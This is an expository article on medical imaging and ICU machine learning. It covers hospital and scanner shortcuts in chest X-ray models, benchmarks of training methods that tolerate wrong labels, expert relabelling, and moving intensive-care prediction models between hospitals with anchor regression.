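Current models often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, sometimes together with the radiologists' reports. The foundation model turns each X-ray into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use to make a diagnosis. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier given only these embeddings identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution from 37 with 46.6% accuracy. Random guessing among 37 institutions would be right about 3% of the time. None of the models' documentation lists these X-rays as training data, so the models had probably not memorised them.

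In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) also recovered traces of an image's source from embeddings. Their source labels came from how the dataset's files were organised, so they may not correspond to hospitals. The method that removed the most of these traces also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most.

As in the pneumonia study, the presence of this information does not prove that a diagnosis depends on it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite an earlier test in which six models trained on images and text all did better on X-rays with drains. They trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of one of the six, MedCLIP. For pneumothorax in the NIH data, the AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

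This is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk. The drain group in the new test included 10,494 images without a pneumothorax, and a model cannot separate sick from healthy patients by spotting drains if both have them. Software labelled the drains in images without a pneumothorax and found one in 46% of them, which seems high even though doctors use drains for other conditions too. It also missed drains in three of five images that the researchers inspected. Among images without a pneumothorax, the model's confidence differed between those with and without a drain, which Pedersen and colleagues take as a sign of a shortcut.

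*RoentMod* (2025) tests for shortcuts more directly, with a program that adds or changes a disease in an existing X-ray. Radiologists checked that the edits were realistic. Many publicly available models, including foundation models, raised their predictions for one disease when the image showed a different one. Adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut.

### Why more hospitals can make it worse

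The obvious remedy is to collect X-rays from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four large public datasets and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, then tested both models on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded each model's accuracy in the group where it was lowest.

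Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the training data then covered both hospitals in the test. With the number of training images held constant, the share rose to 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the rest. Worst-group accuracy usually fell further when the added hospital had few cases of the disease.

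Shortcuts may not explain all of this. Adding many healthy patients lowers a model's predicted risks overall, so fewer sick patients reach a fixed threshold. Developers could correct that part by choosing a new threshold. Adding a second hospital's data nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped them detect pneumonia, which is harder to see.

Compton and colleagues balanced the sites by removing healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both had the same proportion of cases, which removes the overall link between hospital and disease. In the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, balancing improved 45 of the models, but only 33 of these ended up better than a model trained on one hospital. Where pooling had already helped, balancing made 26 of 61 models worse, probably because it discarded useful images. Balancing also changes how common the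 disease is in the training data, so the model's predicted risks need recalibrating before use.

Balancing corrects only for recorded differences. Two hospitals can have the same rate of pneumothorax but very different numbers of chest drains, and balancing will miss that difference if nobody recorded the drains. Balancing cannot fix the first COVID-19 dataset, because neither source had both positive and negative patients. Training methods that remove site effects fail there too, because removing all information about the source would also remove the information about the diagnosis. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and his co-author Joseph Janizek therefore advise that every institution in a study supply data from both positive and negative patients.

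Cropping an image or painting over its markers removes the most visible clues to which hospital it came from, but many others remain, such as differences in exposure and file compression. In Compton and colleagues' study, a network given only an 8 by 8 pixel square from the centre of the image identified the right hospital out of four 73% of the time. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier system that isolated the lungs before making a diagnosis and still showed a bias between databases. A crop around the lungs would also usually leave a chest drain in the picture.

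### Finding a shortcut before use

Developers can first try to predict the disease from only the hospital, scanner and department. If this gives an AUROC of 0.86, as it did for the pneumonia data, a network's pooled score of 0.93 is much less impressive. Developers should also report the AUROC within each hospital and department. A pooled score well above all the separate ones, like 0.931 against 0.805 and 0.733, is a strong sign that the model is using where the image came from.

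External validation comes next, using sick and healthy patients from the same outside hospital. It can expose a model's dependence on local markers and scanners. To find shortcuts that hospitals share, clinicians need to list the patients for whom a mistake would matter most, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax, and label them in the test set. The list may leave out an important group, so someone should also review the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains.

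Software can help with that search. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by their embeddings, 17% of the images in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few. The same method found no useful groups in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to remove irrelevant differences between images from the embeddings, so such a search may miss a group of patients whose images share a subtle scanner fault.

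Once developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can edit it in or out of an image and see whether the prediction changes, using random edits of the same size for comparison. They still need to test the model on real patients to find out how often it fails. A pneumothorax model for an emergency department should be tested on X-rays taken before anyone inserted a drain, with enough collapsed lungs from each scanner to estimate how many it misses. In the Spanish data that Pedersen and colleagues used, the test set included only four collapsed lungs from one of the two scanners.

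## Training on wrong labels: ten methods compared on seven medical image datasets

A model trained on X-rays with wrong diagnoses will learn the wrong thing, even if the images contain no shortcuts. Large medical datasets nearly always contain such label noise, because specialists don't have time to check hundreds of thousands of records. Suppose 5% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the records correctly label 90% of the patients who have it (the label's sensitivity) and 97% of those who don't (its specificity).

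| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as positive | 450 | 285 | 735 |
| Recorded as negative | 50 | 9,215 | 9,265 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 335 labels (3.4%) are wrong, but 285 of the 735 recorded positives (39%) are false. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the healthy produces many false positives.

Real labels can be worse. Software originally labelled the NIH chest X-rays, and radiologists later re-examined a large sample of them. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) compares the two sets of labels. Of 808 images that the software had labelled as pneumonia, the radiologists found no pneumonia-like opacity in 441 (55%). Some of these may not be mistakes, since "pneumonia" and "pneumonia-like opacity" do not mean quite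 the same thing.

When some training labels are wrong, developers can pay experts to correct them or use a robust training method, which is designed to tolerate the errors. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten robust methods with ordinary training. Its benchmark, LNMBench, uses seven datasets, which include tissue slides, skin lesions, eye photographs and chest X-rays.

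### Three patterns of noise

In a noise transition matrix, the entry τ_ij is the probability that a case of true class i has the recorded label j. In the example above, the row for sick patients is 0.90 and 0.10, and the row for healthy patients is 0.03 and 0.97.

The simplest pattern is symmetric noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely. With k classes and a noise rate η, each wrong label has probability η/(k − 1). With nine types of tissue and 20% noise, each of the eight wrong labels has a probability of 2.5%.

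People who label images are more likely to confuse things that look alike. To imitate this, Ma and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled images and used its predictions to pick plausible wrong labels for the other images. They call this instance-dependent noise, because the wrong label depends on the image. But they drew each image's chance of an error at random, so a blurred image was no more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

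The third pattern, real-world noise, consists of errors that arose in practice. Two of the datasets contain retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes can do to the retina. In DRTiD, which has 3,100 photographs, community health workers supplied the training labels and experts agreed on the correct ones. Kaggle DR+ uses a collection of 88,702 photographs that ophthalmologists later regraded. The third dataset, CheXpert, has 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from reports, and eight radiologists labelled its test images.

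### How the methods work

The ten methods belong to four families. One family, matrix estimation, is meant to infer the true labels from the recorded ones. In the example, a group of patients with a true risk of p will have a recorded positive rate of 0.90p + 0.03(1 − p), so if 46.5% of the group are recorded as positive, the true risk is 50%. VolMinNet has a network predict the true class, multiplies the prediction by the matrix, and compares the result with the recorded label. It learns the matrix and the network together. Many combinations of the two fit the recorded labels equally well, so it selects the matrix whose columns enclose the smallest volume. The method assumes that all patients in the same true class have the same chance of each error.

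Other methods change the loss function. The ordinary loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This loss has no upper limit: it is 4.6 when p is 1% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%. A single wrong label can therefore strongly influence a model that gives that label a very low probability. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second term that swaps the prediction and the label in the formula. The swap would produce the logarithm of zero, which SCE replaces with a fixed number such as −4. With −4, the second term equals 4 × (1 − p), so it never exceeds 4. Developers can give this term more weight than the ordinary loss to limit the influence of any one label.

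Selection methods try to leave wrongly labelled images out of training. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training the wrong labels often have a high loss. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks together. In each small batch, each network picks the images with the lowest loss, and the other network learns only from those. Because the two networks start differently, one may filter out errors that the other has begun to memorise. The developer has to set the share of images to discard, usually to match the noise rate, which is seldom known in a hospital.

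Semi-supervised methods keep the suspect images but discard their labels. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the images' losses, one for low losses and one for high, and uses them to calculate how likely each label is to be correct. If a label is probably wrong, the method replaces it with the network's own prediction for training. DivideMix doesn't require the noise rate, but if the network misclassifies an unusual image, it will train on its own mistake.

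### Results for each kind of noise

The table shows the percentage of test images that one method from each family classified correctly. The first four columns are for PathMNIST, a fairly balanced set of nine tissue types from colorectal cancer slides. For every method, Ma and colleagues picked the epoch (a full pass through the training data) after which the model did best on validation images with noisy labels. A developer without clean labels could do the same.

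| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Instance-dependent 20% | Instance-dependent 50% | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 76.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 34.3 |
| VolMinNet | 96.0 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 72.2 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 39.4 |
| SCE | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 55.1 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| Co-teaching | 89.6 | 87.7 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 36.9 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
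| DivideMix | 93.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 67.4 | 33.6 |

Ordinary training reached 93% accuracy with half the labels wrong. This was possible because the errors were spread evenly over eight wrong classes (symmetric noise), so the correct label was still eight times as common as any wrong one. But the developer has to stop training in time. By the last epochs the network had memorised the errors and its accuracy had fallen to 52.3%, compared with 82.8% for Co-teaching. Much of Co-teaching's benefit under symmetric noise is therefore protection against training for too long, which a validation set also provides.

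Robust methods helped more when half the labels had instance-dependent errors. SCE, Co-teaching and DivideMix beat ordinary training by 12 to 14 percentage points. VolMinNet did worse than ordinary training, as one might expect, because it uses a single matrix for errors that vary from image to image.

At 90% noise, no method classified more than 18% of the images correctly. We can learn little from this about hospitals, because symmetric noise at this rate makes the correct label the least common one. By the benchmark's formula, 10% of each class's images keep the correct label and 11.25% get each wrong label.

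The gains mostly disappeared with real errors. None of the ten methods beat ordinary training on DRTiD, and only two did on Kaggle DR+, by less than half a percentage point. Six did on CheXpert. VolMinNet was one of them, but its accuracy fell to 28.6% by the end of training. Ma and colleagues instead rank the methods by their accuracy over the last five epochs, which puts SCE and CDR, a method that restrains the parts of a network that memorise errors, ahead on real-world noise. They write that only SCE beat ordinary training on DRTiD in those epochs, but in their table three other methods did too.

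The benchmark leaves out methods designed specifically for medical data because their code was not public, and some may do better. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) covers a different task, outlining organs and tumours, using models that hospitals train together without sharing images. On six datasets with real labelling errors, a selection method called FedSelect did best overall, but simply averaging the hospitals' models remained competitive.

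### Why rare patients look like errors

Selecting patients by loss does not reliably separate wrong labels from unusual patients. Suppose Co-teaching discards the 3.35% of the 10,000 patients with the highest loss, which is exactly the share of wrong labels. Early in training the model has learned little except that about 7% of patients are recorded as positive, so it predicts that risk for everyone. Recorded positives then have a loss of 2.6 and recorded negatives a loss of 0.08. All 335 discarded patients will be recorded positives, and on average 205 of them really have the disease. This removes almost half of the 450 true cases from training, and 39% of the remaining positives are still false.

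Co-teaching raises the discard rate gradually, so the model learns what typical cases look like before it discards many. The cases at risk of being discarded are then the atypical ones, such as a patient with sepsis but no fever.

Ma and colleagues tested Co-teaching on a set of skin images with seven diagnoses. At 20% instance-dependent noise, it kept nearly all correctly labelled images of the most common class but discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training. Its accuracy was zero for both rare classes and 74.0% overall, compared with 80.6% overall for ordinary training.

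On DRTiD, a dataset of retinal photographs, Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe grades of retinopathy. DISC, a semi-supervised method, recognised healthy eyes better than any other method examined but had almost no success with any grade of disease, so a screening programme that used it would miss nearly everyone with retinopathy.

To test whether class imbalance was the cause, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until the most common tissue type was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. At 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the rare types, which had not happened with the balanced data. CDR, which discards no images, beat ordinary training on every type. The team also modified DISC, partly by giving each class its own threshold for accepting a label. This raised its accuracy on DRTiD from 44.3%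 to 58.2%, close to that of ordinary training. They changed the loss function at the same time, so the thresholds may not account for the whole gain.

*Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (Khanal, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tests a different method, which also keeps examples whose influence on the network stays stable over several epochs, even if their loss is high. When half the labels in a skin disease dataset were wrong, the method still recovered only about 10% of dermatofibromas, a rare skin growth, and 37% of squamous cell carcinomas, a skin cancer.

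### Paying experts to relabel

An expert can look at a surprising case and decide whether the label or the model is wrong. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google tested how much expert review helps with retinal photographs. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 images separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. Of the cases they finally agreed were moderate or worse retinopathy, each specialist alone had found only 74% to 82%. A majority vote of the three found 88%, and the specialists identified the rest only through discussion. When the consensus differed from a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

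Adjudicating the 1.7 million training images would have cost far too much, so the team adjudicated only 3,737 other images and used them to choose settings such as image resolution. The new model's AUROC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier model. But the new model also had more training images and a newer network design, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from better labels.

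Bernhardt and colleagues developed a method for choosing which labels an expert should check first. Their priority score is the loss of the recorded label minus the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. If a model gives an X-ray labelled "no pneumonia" a 95% chance of pneumonia, the loss is 3.0 and the entropy 0.2, so the score is 2.8. If it gives another X-ray with the same label a 60% chance, the score is only about 0.2. The first label is probably an obvious error that one expert can fix, while the second X-ray might need several opinions. Co-teaching would discard the first X-ray because of its high loss, but this method sends it to an expert, who can confirm the label if it is correct and the patient is just unusual.

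In a simulation on 26,684 chest X-rays, about 13% of them mislabelled, even the simplest version of the process needed only a third as many expert labels as random checking to get 90% of the labels right. The process can still miss consistent errors. If billing codes always overlook the same kind of patient, the model learns this pattern, and the wrong labels have a low loss.

Relabelling and robust training can also work together. Khanal and colleagues trained a model on 17,731 skin images with 40% of the labels wrong, then corrected the labels on 3,152 of the images that Co-teaching had rejected. The resulting model did as well as one trained on clean labels, although more than half of the roughly 7,100 wrong labels were never corrected. But the errors were random, and the expert was simulated by a program that looked up the original labels, so its corrections were always right.

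*Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using human annotators and 1,112 electron microscope images from kidney biopsies. Five medical students drew boxes around immune deposits, which help doctors diagnose kidney disease, and three senior pathologists provided the correct boxes. The score is average precision, which is higher when a model finds more deposits with fewer false alarms. A box is correct if it overlaps the true one enough.

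| Training labels and method | Average precision | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Students' labels, ordinary training | 48.4% | 3.5% |
| Students' labels, robust training | 49.9% | 3.5% |
| Students' labels, corrected by software | 56.2% | 3.5% |
| Pathologists relabel selected cases | 67.2% | 26.7% |
| Pathologists label everything | 70.1% | 100% |

Robust training gained 1.6 percentage points, and selective relabelling gained 18.8. The comparison favours relabelling somewhat, because the same group of pathologists corrected the training labels and labelled the test images, so both sets of labels followed the same conventions. The team tried only one robust method, and its cost figures assume that a pathologist's work costs ten times as much as a student's. On a smaller set of blood cell images with artificial errors, robust training gained 0.7 points and relabelling gained 4.8.

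### Why test labels matter most

Random errors in training labels can cancel out, as they did when ordinary training reached 93% accuracy with half the labels wrong, but errors in test labels directly distort the measured performance. In the example with 10,000 patients, a perfect model would flag the 500 who are sick. It would seem to miss 285 of the 735 patients recorded as sick, for a sensitivity of 61%. A model that reproduced every recording error would seem perfect, even though 39% of its alerts would be false.

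Wrong test labels can also make a developer choose the worse model. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two models on everyday photographs after making 40% of the labels wrong in a way that depended on the image. The models' true accuracies were 69.9% and 65.8%, but they scored 45.9% and 46.5% on the noisy labels. Relabelling 10% of the test photographs put the better model ahead by less than 0.1 percentage points, and relabelling 20% widened its lead to 0.6 points.

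The retinal study had a similar problem with far better labels. An intermediate version of the model had an AUROC of 0.978 when measured against the specialists' majority vote and 0.960 against their consensus. This 0.018 difference is as large as the improvement from higher image resolution, as measured against the consensus.

Bernhardt and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before working on the training labels. They also advise against letting the model under test choose which labels to check, because its own mistakes could then go unnoticed. In the example, experts who reviewed all 735 recorded positives, about 7% of the cases, would find 285 of the 335 errors. They would also need to review a random sample of the negatives to estimate how many cases the records had missed. That sample would have to be large, because 1,000 negatives would contain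 only about five missed cases.

### When experts disagree

Adjudication works well when someone has made a mistake that others can point out, such as mistaking dust on the lens for a microaneurysm. But sometimes experts see the same thing and apply different rules. The three specialists in Krause and colleagues' study disagreed about whether an eye with many haemorrhages had moderate or severe disease, because the official definitions did not settle it. They resolved many such disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions, which all three said were stricter than those doctors use in everyday practice. A model tested against their consensus may therefore seem wrong when it grades an eye as most doctors would.

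In other cases the image does not contain enough information. If three of five radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray, a label of "pneumonia" hides the disagreement. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (2026) that datasets should use several annotators and represent this uncertainty. One way is to train the model towards a 60% probability of pneumonia instead of 100%. *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to cases where doctors wrote "maybe" or "not excluded", and reports better results than existing methods. Ma and colleagues followed the usual practice for CheXpert and counted uncertain findings in the training data as negative, which discards the doctors' uncertainty.

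A probability of 60% reflects the radiologists' opinions, and they could all be wrong in the same way. A later or more reliable test is better where one exists. Krause and colleagues also graded macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. Their specialists inferred it from fatty deposits visible in flat photographs. A proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan that shows the retina in depth. Even if the specialists all agreed about the deposits, the retina might not have been swollen.

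## Moving intensive-care models between hospitals: nine databases compared

Training methods designed to handle wrong labels seldom beat ordinary training when the labelling errors were real. Other robust algorithms address dataset shift, such as a move to a new hospital. In the usual test, known as domain generalisation, a developer trains a model on data from several hospitals and then tests it on patients from another hospital. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the patients' data. The alternatives also take into account which hospital each patient came from.

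Much of the medical evidence comes from intensive care units (ICUs), where monitors and frequent blood tests produce detailed records. Several hospitals have released these records to researchers. The best-known databases are MIMIC, from one hospital in Boston, and eICU, from more than 200 hospitals across the United States.

### Early comparisons

CORAL, one of the older methods, compares the internal features that a neural network computes for patients from different hospitals, and penalises differences in how those features vary together. GroupDRO gives more weight in training to whichever hospital the model currently predicts worst. Invariance penalties discourage a model from using relationships that hold at only some hospitals. For example, VREx penalises differences in average loss between hospitals, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow one final formula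 to be the best predictor at every hospital.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a test platform called DomainBed to compare eight such methods with ERM on seven collections of non-medical images, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects. When each method's settings were chosen on held-back images from the training domains, ERM correctly classified an average of 67.0% of the images from new domains, and the other methods 65.5% to 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best published results of other methods on four of the collections. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, altered the training images at random and tuned the settings carefully. A new method can therefore look better than ERM just because its developers compared it with a weak version of ERM.

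How researchers choose the settings can also create a false gain. One of the collections contains handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain. IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the test domain, but 51.8% and 52.0% when they chose them on the training domains. A developer who prepares a model for an unknown hospital can choose settings only on the training domains.

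Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues ran a similar comparison on medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). They trained models on eICU patients from three American regions to predict death in hospital, then tested them on patients from the South. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an AUROC of 0.879, slightly above the 0.852 of a model trained on Southern patients. The regions evidently differed too little to reduce performance, so this test could not show whether any method prevents such a loss.

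Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital were a harder test for models trained on American images. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on the Spanish images. CORAL scored 0.756, but its gain over ERM was smaller than the variation of about 0.05 in ERM's score between runs. Two other methods scored 0.64 and 0.60. When the models predicted eight diagnoses together, ERM did better than all seven alternatives.

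The special methods did help when Zhang and colleagues added an extreme shortcut to the eICU data, a column that matched the outcome for about 90% of patients in the training regions but only 10% in the South. ERM's AUROC fell to 0.305, worse than guessing, and the best alternative reached 0.400. Deleting the column would have restored the AUROC to 0.879. Choosing the settings on a separate group of patients, for whom the column was uninformative, raised ERM's AUROC to 0.678, a much larger gain than any change of algorithm produced.

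Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, used 311,400 ICU stays from two American databases, one Dutch and one Swiss, to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. The AUROC of an acute kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam dropped by 0.21 when it was tested on eICU, one of the American databases. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best model trained on a single database, although they often overestimated risk.

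None of the five special methods tested consistently beat ERM on the same pooled data. GroupDRO came closest, performing significantly better than ERM in two of twelve tests and never significantly worse, but its average AUROC across the twelve was only about 0.001 higher. VREx raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on the Swiss database but lowered it on the other three, including from 0.804 to 0.656 on eICU. The team counted differences as significant at p < 0.1, so about six of the 60 comparisons would count as significant by chance even if all the methods were equally good.

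### Nine databases and four predictions

A method has little chance of identifying which relationships hold everywhere from four databases. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) combined nine databases, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations.

| Database | Source | Years | Patients | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
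| eICU | 207 US hospitals | 2015–2016 | 188,257 | Training and testing |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston hospital | 2008–2022 | 65,204 | Training and testing |
| HiRID | Swiss hospital | 2008–2016 | 33,586 | Training and testing |
| MIMIC-III (part) | Same Boston hospital, older record system | 2001–2008 | 27,337 | Training and testing |
| SICdb | Salzburg, Austria | 2013–2021 | 21,403 | Training and testing |
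| AUMCdb | Amsterdam, Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 19,993 | Training and testing |
| NWICU | 12 hospitals around Chicago | 2020–2022 | 22,969 | Testing only |
| PICdb | Children's hospital in Zhejiang, China | 2010–2018 | 12,565 | Testing only |
| Zigong | Chinese hospital, patients with suspected infection | 2019–2020 | 2,583 | Testing only |

The team decided in advance that NWICU, PICdb and Zigong were the most dissimilar databases and kept them out of training in the main experiments. For tests on these three, the team trained models on all six other databases. To test a model on one of the six, the team trained it on the remaining five.

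Each model made one of four predictions:

- circulatory failure within 8 hours, meaning low blood pressure (or drugs to raise it) together with a blood lactate above 2 mmol/l
- severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours
- the lactate level in 4 hours
- the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in 24 hours

For circulatory failure and kidney injury, only new episodes counted, so a model got no credit for recognising a patient already in failure.

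The databases differ greatly. New circulatory failure followed 17.8% of the observations in eICU but only 1.2% of those in PICdb. The typical creatinine level of the children in PICdb was about half to two-thirds of that in the other databases. Some of the differences come from the labels. PICdb and Zigong rarely recorded mean blood pressure, so the team accepted a missing value as grounds for ruling out circulatory failure in these two databases only. A model can therefore do badly on these two databases partly because the label means something slightly different.

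### How anchor regression works

Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to very ill patients. A model trained on hospital records will therefore learn that patients on vasopressors often die, even if the drugs help them. The drugs should affect blood pressure in much the same way everywhere, but the link between receiving them and being very ill depends on how readily local doctors prescribe them, so it can differ between hospitals.

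Anchor regression looks for signs of such unstable links in a model's average error at each hospital. The residual r of a patient is the true value minus the predicted one. If hospital h has n_h patients with an average residual of m_h, the method chooses the weights that minimise

Σ r² + (γ − 1) × Σ n_h × m_h²,

where the first sum runs over patients and the second over hospitals. The first sum is the ordinary squared error. Within each hospital it splits into two parts:

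Σ r² = Σ (r − m_h)² + n_h × m_h².

The first part is the spread of the residuals around the hospital's average, and the second measures how far off the predictions are on average at that hospital. The penalty adds γ − 1 times the second part, so the method minimises the first part plus γ times the second. With γ = 1 this is ordinary training. A larger γ more heavily penalises predictions that are too high on average at one hospital and too low at another.

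Suppose hospitals A and B each have 100 patients. At each hospital, 20 patients are very ill and have a lactate of 6 mmol/l, and the other 80 have a lactate of 2. The records show only who received vasopressors. Doctors at A give them to the 20 very ill patients, while doctors at B also give them to 30 of the others. The model predicts lactate as a baseline plus a weight for treatment. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the drugs have no effect on lactate.

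Ordinary training pools the 200 patients. Lactate averages 4.29 in the 70 treated patients and 2 in the 130 untreated ones, so the weight for treatment is 2.29. With this weight, predictions are on average 0.34 too low at A and 0.34 too high at B. A larger γ penalises both errors more, which shrinks the weight. A new hospital, C, has the same mix of patients and gives vasopressors to all 20 very ill patients and 60 others. The last three columns show the mean squared error.

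| γ | Weight for treatment | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 0.59 | 2.16 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.99 | 2.70 |
| Very large | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 |

With γ = 10, the error at C falls by more than a quarter, but the error at A more than doubles. At A, treatment identified the very ill patients perfectly, and the penalty makes the model use this information less. With a very large γ, the model ignores treatment and predicts 2.8 for everyone.

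The penalty gives the right answer here because A and B differ only in how they prescribe. If B's patients were also sicker in ways that aren't recorded, the penalty could increase the weight for treatment instead. The larger weight would help only at new hospitals where heavier prescribing also coincides with sicker patients.

For linear models, anchor regression is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error over new hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals, but by more, up to a limit set by γ. The guarantee does not cover new kinds of difference, such as a monitor that no training hospital used. It also does not cover anchor boosting, the version that Londschien and colleagues built from decision trees. Boosting adds up many small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the previous ones.

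### How much it helped

For creatinine, the penalty lowered the squared error of the tree models by about 3% on PICdb and about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU. The team reports no comparable gain for the other four databases. The same penalty improved the linear models on a partly different set of databases, by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III.

For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by about 4% on PICdb and about 1% on some of the other databases. This area summarises the positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on some databases, often the three most dissimilar ones.

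Londschien and colleagues also measured an external model's performance by how many patients from the test hospital a local model needed to match it. They trained the local models on small random groups of these patients, starting with 25. For creatinine, the best penalty roughly doubled the number needed on MIMIC-III with trees, and on eICU, SICdb and Zigong with linear models. Additional patients improve a model very slowly once it has learned the main patterns, so reducing error by even 1% can equal the improvement from many more patients.

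On PICdb, a creatinine model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could match the external models, with or without the penalty. A children's hospital could collect that many records in a few weeks. PICdb therefore had the largest percentage gain even though the external models had little value there to begin with.

These gains also assume a good choice of γ. To choose it without data from the new hospital, the team left out one training database at a time and took the γ with the lowest average error on the databases left out. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for hospitals like the training ones but too small for dissimilar ones. The problem is milder than with the coloured digits, but a new hospital still can't know the best γ before testing on its own data, so it may get less than the reported improvement.

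The team then replaced the database with other groupings in the penalty, such as admission type, ward and year, or even the individual patient. These still improved results for lactate on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. So did diagnosis codes, although hospitals assign them at the end of a stay and the theory requires a grouping that the patient's course cannot influence. Londschien and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust to violations of its assumptions. Part of the gain may also have little to do with stable causes. In the linear models, increasing ordinary regularisation, which keeps all the weights small, tenfold reduced the best γ by about the same factor, so the two penalties may partly have the same effect.

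### When to use local data

Most hospitals that want a model have some records of their own. Londschien and colleagues compared three ways to use them.

A hospital with very few local patients does best to use the external model unchanged, because refitting it would mostly fit random variation. With more patients, refitting the external model works better. Refitting a linear model means choosing weights that fit the local patients while penalising differences from the external weights. Refitting a tree model means keeping the splits, such as whether lactate is above 3, and updating the predicted value at the end of each branch. Estimating these values takes fewer patients than finding the splits. With enough local patients, a model trained only on them is best, and adding external data does not improve it.

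The number of local patients at which the best choice changes depends on the hospital and the prediction. For the tree models on eICU, HiRID, AUMCdb and the two MIMIC databases, a purely local model needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to match the external model. A refitted model overtakes the external one with fewer local patients than that. The external data stopped adding any benefit at around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. They helped less on SICdb and the three dissimilar databases. For lactate and creatinine on PICdb, a purely local model needed data from only about 100 children to match the external one.

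The upper end of these ranges is uncertain because only eICU and MIMIC-IV have more than 50,000 patients, and for the other databases the team extended the curves beyond the available data. The two MIMIC databases also come from the same hospital, so models tested on one were trained partly on data from that same hospital.

Even so, the ranges are useful for planning. The Amsterdam database gained about 20,000 patients in 14 years. At that rate, a hospital would need about 7 years to collect 10,000 patients and 35 years to collect 50,000, and treatments would change in the meantime. A typical adult ICU will probably spend most of that time in the range where refitting works best. Refitting requires reliable labels for local patients, but far fewer than building a model from scratch.

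### More data instead of a special method

Another approach is to train a larger model on more data without changing the training method. In 2025, Manuel Burger and Gunnar Rätsch, who also worked on the anchor study, did this with colleagues to build a foundation model for intensive care. According to Londschien and colleagues, Burger and Rätsch's group found a "square-root" scaling law, in which quadrupling the external data improves performance about as much as doubling the local data.

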